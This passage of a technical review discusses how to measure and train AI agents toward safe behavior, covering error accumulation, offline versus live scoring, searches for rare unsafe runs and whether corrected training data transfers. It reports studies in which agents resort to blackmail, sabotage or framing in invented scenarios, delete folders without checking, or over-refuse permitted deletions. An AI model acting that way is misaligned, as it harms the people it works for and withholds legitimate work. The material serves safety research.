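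He et al. also deliberately shuffled the words of real histories, which nearly doubled the error in the model's next-word distribution. But the quality of the text recovered as the model went on writing. They suggest that this recovery prevents errors from building up. They acknowledge that their measure does not capture overall quality, since a model that ignores its history would pass the test easily.

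The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. If the 39% excess for plain sampling built up linearly over 512 tokens, it would have been about 5% at 60 tokens, not far from the few percent that He and colleagues found. He and colleagues also used measures that were bounded or based on word overlap, while a sum of log ratios gives great weight to a few very bad predictions.

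Later work mostly finds that errors accumulate, especially over long sequences. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a student model with its teacher on 1,000 held-out examples and finds that the gap between the student's error on given text and on its own text widens with length. *DistillLens* (2026) still uses the excess accumulated error, with the teacher as the expert. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) gives the most direct test, using a model that generates streams of 500 market messages. The streams' divergence from real data was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 messages as in the first 25, while the divergence between real data and other real data stayed flat. More training on given histories did not slow the accumulation, but training against a critic that scored whole sequences reduced it by 26% (95% interval 20% to 33%).

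*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues against treating every token as an independent chance of failure. A transformer can look back at what it wrote, so its error rate can fall as well as rise as it goes on, and most tokens depend little on distant context. The argument fits agents, since usually only a few steps in a run matter. But recovering in text only means returning to good sentences, which doesn't undo an irreversible action.

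### When step accuracy predicts success

Developers of agents that operate phones, browsers and desktops face a similar problem, because scoring recorded steps is cheap and running live tasks is slow. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, derive conditions under which the cheap score is informative. They use four quantities:

- H is the maximum number of steps.
- M is the agent's average probability of taking the recorded action in the recorded states.
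- η is its average probability of taking some other valid action there, which the offline score counts as wrong.
- C is the concentrability coefficient used earlier to measure coverage, taken at the step where it is largest.

The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action. The probability of failure is then at most the sum, over H steps, of the probability of an invalid action at each step. In the recorded states, that probability averages 1 − M − η. In the agent's own states, it is at most C times as large. The probability J of completing the task therefore satisfies

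J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

With ten steps, M + η = 0.98 and C = 1, the agent is guaranteed to complete at least 80% of tasks. This guarantee is close to the earlier 82% and doesn't require independence. It falls to 50% with C = 2.5 and to zero with C = 5.

The bound shows two ways the offline score can mislead. The agent may drift into states that are rare in the data, which raises C, or it may shift from the recorded action to an equally good one, which lowers M without doing harm. Yang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, which keeps the agent close to its starting policy, limits both effects. Their proof for C divides by the probability of the rarest state in the data. For text histories this probability is so small that the result guarantees nothing, so the support for the penalty comes from the experiments.

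In those experiments, they scored many checkpoints of two models on recorded phone tasks and in AndroidWorld, a live phone environment. The correlation between the scores was 0.76 overall, 0.89 for checkpoints trained with the penalty, and 0.63 for those trained without it. Neighboring checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the evidence is thinner than the number of points suggests. Several variants of the 3-billion-parameter model show how loose the relationship can be:

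| Training | Recorded steps matched | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning with more weight on actions | 44.5% | 13.0% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| The same, with a small KL penalty | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| The same, but with no written reasoning in training or use | 48.7% | 12.2% |

Giving actions more weight, and adding examples without reasoning, left step accuracy about the same but more than doubled online success. Removing the reasoning lowered step accuracy by 7 points and halved online success. The online scores have standard errors of up to about 4 points, so small differences between them mean little.

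Across very different models, step accuracy tends to rise with online success. AgentNetBench, a set of 100 recorded desktop tasks, accepts several actions at each step, so fewer valid alternatives are marked wrong. Scores on it follow a power law with success on OSWorld, a live desktop benchmark, when agents have at most 15 steps. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gets 67.0% of recorded steps right and completes 4.4% of live tasks. OpenAI's computer-use agent gets 73.1% right and completes 26.0%. A small difference in step accuracy can therefore accompany a large difference in live success, and noise may dominate a comparison of similar models. The best model tested on both benchmarks got 79.1% of steps right. If steps were independent, that accuracy would predict 10% success on ten-step tasks, but the model completed about 30% of live tasks, partly because agents can correct their mistakes.

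Online scores can be much higher than offline ones. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), people watched web agents attempt 90 tasks on live sites.

| Agent | Every recorded step matched | All but one matched | Completed on live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4V, choosing from a list of page elements | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
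| GPT-4V, with a person locating the element | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The record contains only one way to do each task, and the agents found others. The ranking based on offline scores was also wrong, since the small fine-tuned model scored higher than GPT-4 offline but lower online. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes offline success as a lower bound on true success. This is because an agent that always picks its most probable action and matches every recorded step would follow the same path on its own if the site behaved the same way.

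Models that judge actions show a similar gap between recorded histories and live runs. The scorer in *IntentScore* (2026) picks the better of two recorded actions 97.5% of the time. When it chose among three candidate actions at each step of an agent's live run, success on OSWorld rose from 45.2% to 52.1%. Part of the shortfall arises because only 2.19 of the three candidates were distinct on average. The paper also suggests training the scorer on data from agents. A developer should check a safety judge against human labels on both recorded and free-running steps, because a judge that is less accurate in unfamiliar states would distort the measured gap.

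### What changes when the outcome is safety

Many more actions are safe than useful. In the disk task, the agent can safely list the files, look for open handles, ask the operator or leave the folder alone. A score that accepts only the recorded action would count the other three as failures. Training might also change which of these the agent prefers, which would change the score without changing the agent's safety. If a judge labels each action instead, the score measures M + η directly, and valid alternatives don't distort it.

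Recovery matters less for irreversible harm than for task success. An agent that clicks on the wrong menu can go back and still complete its task, which is one reason online success exceeds the product of the step scores. When harm is irreversible, one unsafe step decides the outcome, so the product rule describes the free-running score better. The gap between scores on given histories and in free-running use is also less likely to reverse.

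The comparison between the two scores can still reverse, because an incompetent agent may never reach the dangerous choice. Suppose an agent finds a large directory in only 40% of its runs and deletes it without checking in a quarter of those. It is safe in 90% of all runs but in only 75% of the runs where it found one. If it was safe on 85% of the given histories that involve such a choice, the overall score makes it look safer on its own, although it is less safe when it faces the choice. The developer should therefore report how many runs reached a state where a harmful action was available, and the safety rate in those runs. The developer should also report task completion, because an agent that refuses to delete anything would get a perfect safety score but fail every task that requires deletion.

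Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that each look harmless, such as copying a password into a log and later publishing the log. Judging one step at a time may miss this in both conditions. Judging whole runs would catch it only in free-running use, so the gap between the two conditions' scores would partly reflect the difference in judging.

### Unsafe runs that sampling misses

After training, unsafe runs may be rare, and a test with few runs can easily miss them. If an agent is unsafe in 1% of runs, a test of 50 runs has a 61% chance of including no unsafe ones. When all n runs in a test are safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the unsafe rate is about 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 safe runs, with no unsafe ones, to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. Even a rate below 0.1% may be too high, since an agent that is unsafe in 0.05% of runs would produce five unsafe runs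 a day at 10,000 runs a day.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose to search for unsafe runs instead of waiting for them. Their system, BOA, defines the safety score as a share of probability:

S = Σ over safe runs r in 𝒯 of P(r) / Σ over all runs r in 𝒯 of P(r)

P(r) is the probability of a run r under the decoding settings used in deployment. The set 𝒯 contains the runs that are not too improbable for their length. A run of n tokens is in 𝒯 if P(r) is at least ε times L(n), where L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of runs at least n tokens long. The threshold depends on length because the probability of any text shrinks with every token.

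BOA builds a tree of possible runs, four tokens at a time. It explores many branches at first, then concentrates on those that a judge model rates most likely to turn unsafe. When a branch completes a tool call, BOA executes the call and continues from the result. Each branch's score is the average of its continuations' scores, weighted by probability.

Lin and colleagues tested four older open models on 72 prompts from a safety benchmark. On prompts where greedy decoding had produced a safe run from every model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.88, so the search found unsafe behavior that greedy decoding had not revealed. On prompts where the models had disagreed, the scores ranged from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.55 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The search took two to six minutes per prompt on average.

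The ranking of models is easier to trust than the scores themselves. The formula weights runs by probability, but the paper describes the score in its experiments as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labels safe. Because the search favors unsafe branches, an unweighted fraction would make agents look more dangerous than they are. The threshold is also stricter than it appears. A few unusually predictable runs dominate the average L(n), so most of an agent's ordinary long runs may fall below the threshold and not count. BOA also counts malformed tool calls as safe, which favors weak models.

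Replayed starts offer a simpler way to estimate a rare rate. Suppose 20 of 200 free runs reach the database directory, and the agent deletes it in none of them. The developer saves the history at that point in each of the 20 runs and samples 100 next steps from each. If 10 of these 2,000 steps delete the database, then

P(deletion at that step) ≈ (20 / 200) · (10 / 2,000) = 0.05%

The expected number of such deletions in the original 200 runs is 0.1, so seeing none was not reassuring. The extra 2,000 steps took about as much compute as another 200 ten-step runs. The estimate depends on the quality of the 20 histories, and if all 10 deletions come from one of them, it is based on a single case.

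## Testing which measure predicts transfer

No published study appears to have tested whether any of the four measures predicts how safely an agent acts after training on corrected data. The evidence so far comes mostly from mathematics, software and interface tasks. The most relevant safety studies either concern chat or report no distances, and they give some reason to doubt that the data closest to the agent's own behavior is the best to train on.

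### The nearest evidence on safety

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained chat models to handle harmful requests, using nine versions of the safe responses for each model. Some versions repeated one fixed refusal, while others explained what was harmful about each request. The researchers then trained the models further on harmless data. They also measured the perplexity of each trained model's safe responses under the original model. Their results give the following rank correlations between perplexity and the share of harmful responses:

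| Safety data | Right after safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| SorryBench | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| BeaverTails | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Perplexity was almost unrelated to how safe a model was at first, and moderately related to how much harmful behavior it showed later. With nine versions, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, and none of these does. Fixed refusals, unlike the other responses, are also the same for every request, which may matter more than their perplexity. The perplexity was computed on the trained model's responses, so a developer could not have known it before training.

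*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares on-policy with off-policy training more directly, again in chat. It transfers safety from one 1.7-billion-parameter model to another, then fine-tunes the student on mathematics. This fine-tuning could weaken the student's resistance to attacks even more after off-policy transfer than after ordinary safety training.

The most relevant results for agents come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and tested it in invented scenarios where an agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

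| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Model's own safe responses in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, responses written under an added ethical prompt | 29 million | 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | About 3 million | 19% |

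Distance would probably have been a poor predictor of how much each of these datasets helped. The model's own responses in similar scenarios are close to its policy and to the test, yet they helped least of the complete datasets. The advice data consists of conversations without tool calls, so it can cover hardly any of the agent's states, but it matched a dataset 28 times its size. In the rewriting step, the model revises its answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles in view. This step probably makes the answer less likely under the normal prompt, yet it accounts for most of the benefit. Kutasov and colleagues give no likelihood or coverage figures, so these distance rankings are inferences. They still show why an experiment has to vary the quality of a correction separately from its distance.

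### Many edits of the same failures

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides a template. The experiments use ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, a second simulates its tools and a third scores the run. In one task, a user with an almost full disk asks the agent to delete some files. Plaut randomly assigned half of the tasks to training and the rest to testing, and repeated the whole procedure with three different splits.

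To compare the measures, a developer could collect one agent's unsafe runs on the training tasks and edit every run in each combination of these choices:

| Choice | Options | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the edit | Single step, regenerated ending, full rewrite | Coverage and importance weights |
| Style | Agent's, corrector's | Likelihood and importance weights |
| Corrector's judgment | Strong, weak | Quality |
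| Extra examples from the agent's other routes to danger | Without, with | Coverage |

This gives 24 datasets. Without the crossing, a stronger corrector would usually also write less like the agent, so the developer couldn't tell whether quality or distance explained a result. Some combinations have to be built carefully. For example, the developer can get weak judgment in a familiar style by having the strong corrector's model reword a weak model's decision without changing the decision itself.

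Before any training, the developer computes likelihood, coverage and importance weights, and records which version of each measure to test and whether higher values should predict more or less transfer. To compute coverage, the developer uses the original agent under a cautious instruction in place of the trained agent. The developer can include the gap between safety scores only by measuring it after a short pilot run, and counts the resources used by that run as a disadvantage of the measure.

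Each training configuration took Plaut about 20 GPU-hours, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Trying four training settings on each of the 24 datasets, then repeating the best setting with two more random seeds, would take 144 runs. At 20 GPU-hours per run, that is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 120 GPU-days. Plaut's full set of experiments took about 400 GPU-days.

Plaut used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one recorded trajectory over another, so the results may not carry over exactly to supervised fine-tuning. But they do show that off-policy data can change an agent's behavior on new tasks. The training trajectories came from 27 model versions, including three of the four models Plaut trained. The fourth, Mistral NeMo, contributed no trajectories, but its results were similar to the others'.

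### What to measure after training

Studies of fine-tuning often combine three outcomes:

- **Learning** means that the agent acts safely in free-running use on the training tasks.
- **Retention** means that it keeps its other abilities.
- **Transfer** means that the safe behavior carries over to tasks outside the training set.

A measure may predict only one of learning, retention and transfer. For example, if the corrections teach the agent to check one particular folder, learning and retention could both be perfect while transfer is zero. The developer therefore needs three correlations per measure, one for each outcome.

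Safety and helpfulness also need separate scores. Across all the trained models in Plaut's experiments, changes in safety correlated with changes in helpfulness at about −0.88, so a measure that predicted only how cautious the agent became would appear to predict safety. On ToolEmu's scale from 0 to 3, a total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. An agent that gathers information and then acts safely scores 3 for both, but none of the trained models learned a strategy that was both safe and helpful.

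The developer can detect over-refusal by adding a harmless version of each dangerous task. In the harmless version of the disk task, nothing uses the export folder and its owner has confirmed that it can be deleted. An agent that still leaves the folder alone, or keeps asking for confirmation, has learned to avoid deletion rather than to check whether it is safe.

Two benchmarks show how a single safety score can mislead. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), on computer-use agents, notes that its outcome score does not distinguish continuing safely from refusing or failing the task. *MANIGUARD* (2026), which tests robot policies, separates runs in which the robot engages with the task from runs in which it does not. Fine-tuning one policy, SmolVLA, on safe demonstrations raised its violation rate over all runs from 16.8% to 37.3%, but the rate fell among runs in which it engaged. Before fine-tuning,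 the policy had looked safe partly because it often did nothing relevant to the task.

The judge can also mistake degraded output for harmful output. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single character, and a standard safety classifier labeled many of these answers unsafe. If distant data damages an agent's ability to write coherent text, the same error could make distance correlate with measured harm. Checking the coherence of the outputs guards against this. Plaut also made sure that the judge whose scores shaped the training data never evaluated the resulting model.

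### Simple baselines

To be useful, any of the four measures has to predict transfer better than alternatives that take much less work. The obvious alternatives are the length of the corrections, the number of trained tokens, a language model's rating of the corrections' quality, and the corrector's own safety score. In the mathematics experiments by Yang, Lai and colleagues, average length had a correlation of 0.53 with the student's later accuracy, slightly higher than the 0.49 for mean surprisal. The correlation for the teacher's own performance was only 0.23, so the teacher that performs best may not be the best one to learn from.

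A measure can also do well only because it overlaps with a baseline. The partial correlation removes the baseline's contribution:

r(m, s | q) = ( r(m, s) − r(m, q) · r(s, q) ) / √( (1 − r(m, q)²) · (1 − r(s, q)²) )

where m is the measure, s the safety result and q the quality rating. Suppose closeness to the agent has a correlation of 0.6 with safety, quality has one of 0.65, and the two have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. The partial correlation between closeness and safety is then 0.27. Closeness looked nearly as good as quality, but it adds little for a developer who already has the ratings.

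### How little a small test proves

The usual confidence interval for a correlation r from n datasets starts with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ · log( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.6 and n = 11, z is 0.69 and its standard error is 0.35. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.00 to 1.39, which corresponds to correlations from about 0 to 0.88, so the measure could be anywhere from useless to a strong predictor of transfer.

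| Datasets | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.6 | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.00 to 0.88 | 50% |
| 24 | 0.26 to 0.81 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | Over 99% |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | Over 99% |

These figures assume that the datasets are independent, but all 24 are edits of the same failures, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Showing that one measure is better than another also takes much more data than showing that either works. If two measures have true correlations with transfer of 0.6 and 0.4, and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, we need about 130 datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment with 24 datasets can therefore reject useless measures, but it can't reliably rank the good ones.

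Testing many versions of each measure makes false discoveries likely, which is the reason to choose the versions in advance. If a developer tries ten unrelated measures with no predictive value, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 40%.

Noise in the safety scores also weakens the correlations. If the true rates of the 24 agents have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of 3.5 points from 200 free runs reduces a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.49. Three seeds with 200 runs each cut the sampling error to 2 points, and averaging over seeds also reduces variation from training.

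A follow-up experiment can test the measure that best predicts transfer more directly. The developer edits a new set of failures in several ways, uses the measure to choose one dataset and a quality rating to choose another, and trains an agent on each. With 600 runs per agent and safety rates near 60%, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points, ignoring variation between seeds. Detecting a smaller difference would take more runs, though a measure that improves safety by less than 8 points may still be worth using if it is easy to compute.

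### Learning rate and batch size

The same dataset can produce very different models. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model twice on the same tool-use examples, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the batch size, the number of examples per update, between runs.

| Training | Tool use | Average of six other abilities | Instruction following | General knowledge |
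|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 65.0% | 73.3% | 71.8% |
| Learning rate 0.00001, batch size 16 | 66.3% | 63.5% | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| Learning rate 0.00005, batch size 64 | 67.4% | 54.3% | 40.1% | 70.5% |

The two trained models differ by about one correct answer on the 97-example tool-use test, but by 9 points in retained ability. Both started from the same original model and were trained on the same data, so no measure computed from them before training, such as likelihood, coverage or importance weights, could have predicted the difference.

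The gap was even larger in an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training it on general-knowledge questions with one learning rate and batch size lowered its average score on five other tests by 33 points. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, the average rose by 0.6 points, and the model also learned more of the new material.

Most of the losses occurred on tests that require the model to write an answer, including two on safety. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by about 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. An agent has to write every action, so multiple-choice tests would understate how much ability it had lost.

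Using one learning rate for all 24 datasets would not solve the problem, because the best rate may depend on the distance. On a matched batch of harmful prompts, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that the gradient at the output layer was eight times as large for a fixed refusal as for natural responses. Under plain gradient descent, the first update to that layer would also be eight times as large. Common optimizers remove much of this effect by rescaling their updates, but a rate that works for familiar text may still be too high for unfamiliar text. A rate that is too low can also hide a difference. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that conservative learning rates may have led earlier studies to underestimate how much fine-tuning weakens safety.

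Each dataset therefore needs its own search, with the same number of attempts. Joshi and colleagues choose the setting that maximizes

U = gain on the new task + change in the average of other abilities

on validation data. Choosing by the gain alone, when they trained the Qwen model on chemistry questions, added 2.2 points of gain and cost 7.1 points of retention. They also propose a shortcut that starts with the smallest batch and searches lower learning rates if the model forgets more than 2 points, and higher ones otherwise. It tried 4 of 21 settings and found the best one for two of three tasks. For corrected data, the gain would be the rise in runs that are both safe and successful, measured on tasks that are in neither the training set nor the final test.

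### RL's Razor

Distance still predicts forgetting well in some experiments if one measures it between the models before and after training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compute

E over x from the new task of KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

where π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one. The calculation uses only inputs from the new task, so a developer doesn't have to list all the old abilities that might suffer.

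The test of this idea used a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different networks could solve the task perfectly. The test measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had previously learned to classify.

| Change between the two networks | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
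|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three versions | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two versions | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For language models, the first of these measures explained 71% of the variation. Reinforcement learning changed the models less than supervised fine-tuning did and caused less forgetting at the same performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to on-policy training, because a model that learns from its own samples tends to move to a nearby solution. However, supervised fine-tuning caused the least forgetting when they trained the small network on the correct labels closest to its original outputs.

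Joshi and colleagues dispute the importance of on-policy training. With well-chosen settings, their off-policy fine-tuning retained about as much as an on-policy method on two of three tasks, though it did clearly worse on legal questions. The disagreement is more about what causes forgetting than about the KL divergence. A lower learning rate may produce a smaller divergence, in which case both sets of results fit the same curve. Computing the divergence for the two tool-use models above would test this. Joshi and colleagues also tracked the training loss and the distance the weights had moved, and neither predicted severe forgetting. This is consistent with the weak results for weight changes in the small network.

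The relationship is not universal, since Nie's two models drifted equally far but forgot different amounts, though Nie measured distance differently. The relationship also concerns only retention. In the disk run, the developer wants the chance of a folder check to rise from 2% to 90%, which produces a divergence of 2.2 nats at that decision. A model that learned nothing would have zero divergence and perfect retention. For corrected data, divergence is therefore most useful for comparing models that have become equally safe.

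### Safety on unfamiliar tasks

Good results on the training tasks may be a poor predictor of transfer, and the problem seems worse for safe behavior than for behavior in general. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, then measured how far each agent's outputs differed from its teacher's on the same inputs.

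| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Language model using customer-management software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The language-model agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks. On new tasks, the error in imitating the safe teacher rose by 9.5, while the error in imitating the other rose by 1.2. The safe teacher, for instance, notified the user before saving personal information and warned about an invalid email address.

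Slutzky and colleagues argue that safe behavior depends on the task in a more complicated way than unsafe behavior does. In the disk example, an unsafe agent can follow nearly the same rule on every server, which is to delete the largest old folder. The safe choice depends on whether a program uses the folder, whether a backup exists and whom to ask.

They prove a version of this for a simple control problem. The system's next state is Ax + Bu + Dw, where x is its current state, u the controller's action and w a disturbance. A matrix Q defines the task by specifying which states are costly, and R specifies the cost of actions. For each task there is a best controller K(Q). The Lipschitz constant of K is the largest change in the controller relative to the change in the task, so a high constant means that similar tasks can require very different controllers. Under several technical conditions,

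Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / ( ‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ) · Lip(K_unsafe)

where K_safe also has to handle the worst possible disturbances. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and describes how closely the matrices align.

If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the factor is 1 / (6‖A‖). It is about 17 when ‖A‖ = 0.01 but falls below 1 when ‖A‖ exceeds about 0.17, where the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. In simulations, the safe constant was consistently larger, even where the theorem did not guarantee it. The theorem covers only this control problem, and the step from a high constant to poor generalization relies on other research.

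The language-model experiment has limits too. The student had only a billion parameters, and the error measures disagreement with the teacher on given inputs, not harm when the student acts on its own. The safe teacher also had the safety rules in its prompt, but the student's input contained only the task, the web pages and earlier commands. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how hard it is to infer hidden rules from examples.

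Distances measured only on the training tasks probably could not reveal such a failure. Suppose that in every training task the danger is that a program is still writing to a folder, and in a new task the danger is that the folder holds the only backup. Likelihood and importance weights on the training tasks would be the same whether or not the agent later thinks to ask about backups. Coverage can use rollouts from the new tasks without needing corrections for them. But it assumes that similar states call for similar actions, which can fail when the Lipschitz constant is high. For example, a history leading to a disposable folder and one leading to the only backup might have nearly identical embeddings.

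A more informative test groups the tasks by type of danger and leaves one group out of training. The developer also writes corrections for that group, but uses them only for scoring. If training makes the safe decision more likely in the included groups but not in the omitted one, the agent has probably learned particular precautions instead of a general habit of checking. Repeating this for each group multiplies the number of training runs, so each run may have to be short.

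The final free-running test should leave out whole groups for the same reason. A random split like Plaut's tests new tasks but mostly familiar dangers. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to their test lowered misalignment on that test but not on a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice data did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior, even though that data was the least similar to the test.

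## Changing the data when the distance is large

If the corrected data lies far from the agent's behavior, a developer can change the data before training on it. The right change depends on which measure showed the large distance.

| Reading | Change to the data | What may stay wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High surprisal in steps that needed no edit | Restore the agent's own text, or have the agent reword the steps | The decision at the edited step |
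| The same, where rewording isn't possible | Leave those tokens out of the loss | The histories, which keep the corrector's wording |
| Low coverage of the states the agent visits | Correct the agent in states it reached itself | The corrector's judgment in those states |
| A few importance weights dominate | Cap the weights, or collect other data | With a cap, behavior that the data lacks |

In the full rewrite of the disk run, the tokens outside step 6 account for 180 of the 244 excess nats. Masking them from the loss removes those nats from training, but step 6 still follows five steps in the corrector's voice, so the example still covers few of the agent's states. Restoring the agent's original text for steps 1 to 5 solves both problems there. No original exists for the steps after the folder check, so the agent has to write them. The developer should choose which tokens to mask by their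 position in the run, not by their surprisal, because a rule that drops every improbable token would also drop the confident disagreements that make up the correction.

Capping the weights can make an estimate stable but badly wrong. At step 6 of the disk run, weighting the corrector's runs toward the agent's behavior left an effective sample size of 5.2%. A cap of 1 raised it only to 9.7%. A cap of 0.1 raised it to 68%, but deletions then made up only 20% of the weighted data, although the agent deletes the folder in 98% of its runs. Fresh rollouts are usually the better remedy.

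### Rewriting in the model's own words

The simplest way to lower surprisal is to let the model write its own training data. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tried this on about 48,000 mathematics problems with reference solutions:

1. The model attempts each problem ten times. If any attempt reaches the right answer, a random correct one replaces the reference solution.
2. If all ten fail, the model reads the reference solution and makes ten more attempts in its own words. A correct one again replaces the reference.
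3. If these fail too, the reference solution stays.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model without instruction tuning, solved 60% of the problems alone and another 24% with guidance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 56% alone and 34% with guidance.

Zhao and colleagues did measure distance, as the log-probability of the solutions under each model. The table shows the same figures as surprisal.

| | Reference solution | Replacement | Reduction |
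|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, solved alone | 184 nats | 83 nats | 55% |
| Qwen, solved with guidance | 281 nats | 259 nats | 8% |
| Llama, solved alone | 193 nats | 128 nats | 34% |
| Llama, solved with guidance | 342 nats | 303 nats | 11% |

Judging by their size, these figures are probably totals per solution, so shorter solutions may explain part of the reduction. Guidance, which applies to the problems the model couldn't solve, lowered surprisal only slightly. Those problems are the closest match to an agent's unsafe runs.

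They then fine-tuned each model, with and without importance weights. The data source's probabilities are unknown, so they set these to 1. Each token's weight is then the model's own probability for it, as in an existing method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 15.4% |
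| Reference solutions | 23.2% | 11.4% |
| Rewritten solutions | 30.3% | 19.1% |
| Reference solutions, weighted | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| Rewritten solutions, weighted | 42.0% | 24.1% |

Rewriting helped in all four comparisons. But the replacements also passed an answer check, and they may differ from the references in length and format. The experiment has no condition with equally well-checked solutions from another model, so it can't separate the effect of closeness from the effect of quality.

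An ablation on the Qwen model gives some reason to doubt that lower surprisal explains the gains. Replacing only the solutions the model found on its own added 2.2 points to weighted training, and replacing only the guided ones added 1.8. These gains were close even though the solutions found without guidance were two and a half times as numerous and each lowered surprisal by about 101 nats, compared with 21 for each guided one. Replacing both kinds added 5.4 points.

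These weights, like the entropy-based ones, are poorly suited to safety edits. With a weight of 0.02, the folder check would have one fiftieth of its normal effect on the model.

### Training a rewriter to lower surprisal

A solution that a model writes with the reference in view can still be improbable once the reference is gone, which is the prompt mismatch of self-written repairs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, address this by training the rewriter. Their rewriter is the original model plus a small set of trainable weights. It reads a problem and its reference solution, writes ten versions, and learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

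r = c · (1 + λ₁ · f + λ₂ · v)

Here c is 1 if the final answer is right and a judge model finds the reasoning valid, and 0 otherwise. The term v rewards versions that differ in meaning from the others in the group, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two bonuses. The familiarity term is

f = 1 / (1 + exp(z)), with z = (ℓ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where ℓ is the version's mean surprisal under the original model, which sees only the problem. If the valid versions average 0.60 nats per token with a standard deviation of 0.10, a version at 0.50 nats has f = 0.73 and one at 0.70 has f = 0.27.

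Wang and colleagues trained the rewriter on 50,000 problems, then used it on another 50,000. They kept the reference solution wherever the rewrite failed the check, and fine-tuned the original model in the ordinary way. Each cell below gives accuracy in mathematics, then in other subjects.

| Training | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% / 27.3% | 18.9% / 45.2% | 10.6% / 40.5% |
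| Reference solutions | 15.4% / 22.6% | 21.8% / 37.3% | 15.4% / 32.8% |
| *Mind the Gap* rewriting, without weights | 12.9% / 24.4% | 20.3% / 40.4% | 14.6% / 34.4% |
| Trained rewriter | 15.1% / 25.9% | 21.1% / 43.2% | 16.5% / 37.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on the problems | 12.9% / 25.9% | 19.8% / 43.2% | 13.6% / 36.3% |

Training on the trained rewriter's output preserved much more ability in other subjects than training on the reference solutions, and improved mathematics about as much. Wang and colleagues removed the bonuses in turn, using the 3-billion-parameter model, to find out which part of the reward mattered.

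| Reward | Mathematics | Other subjects | Rewrites that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, familiarity and diversity | 21.1% | 43.2% | 75.0% |
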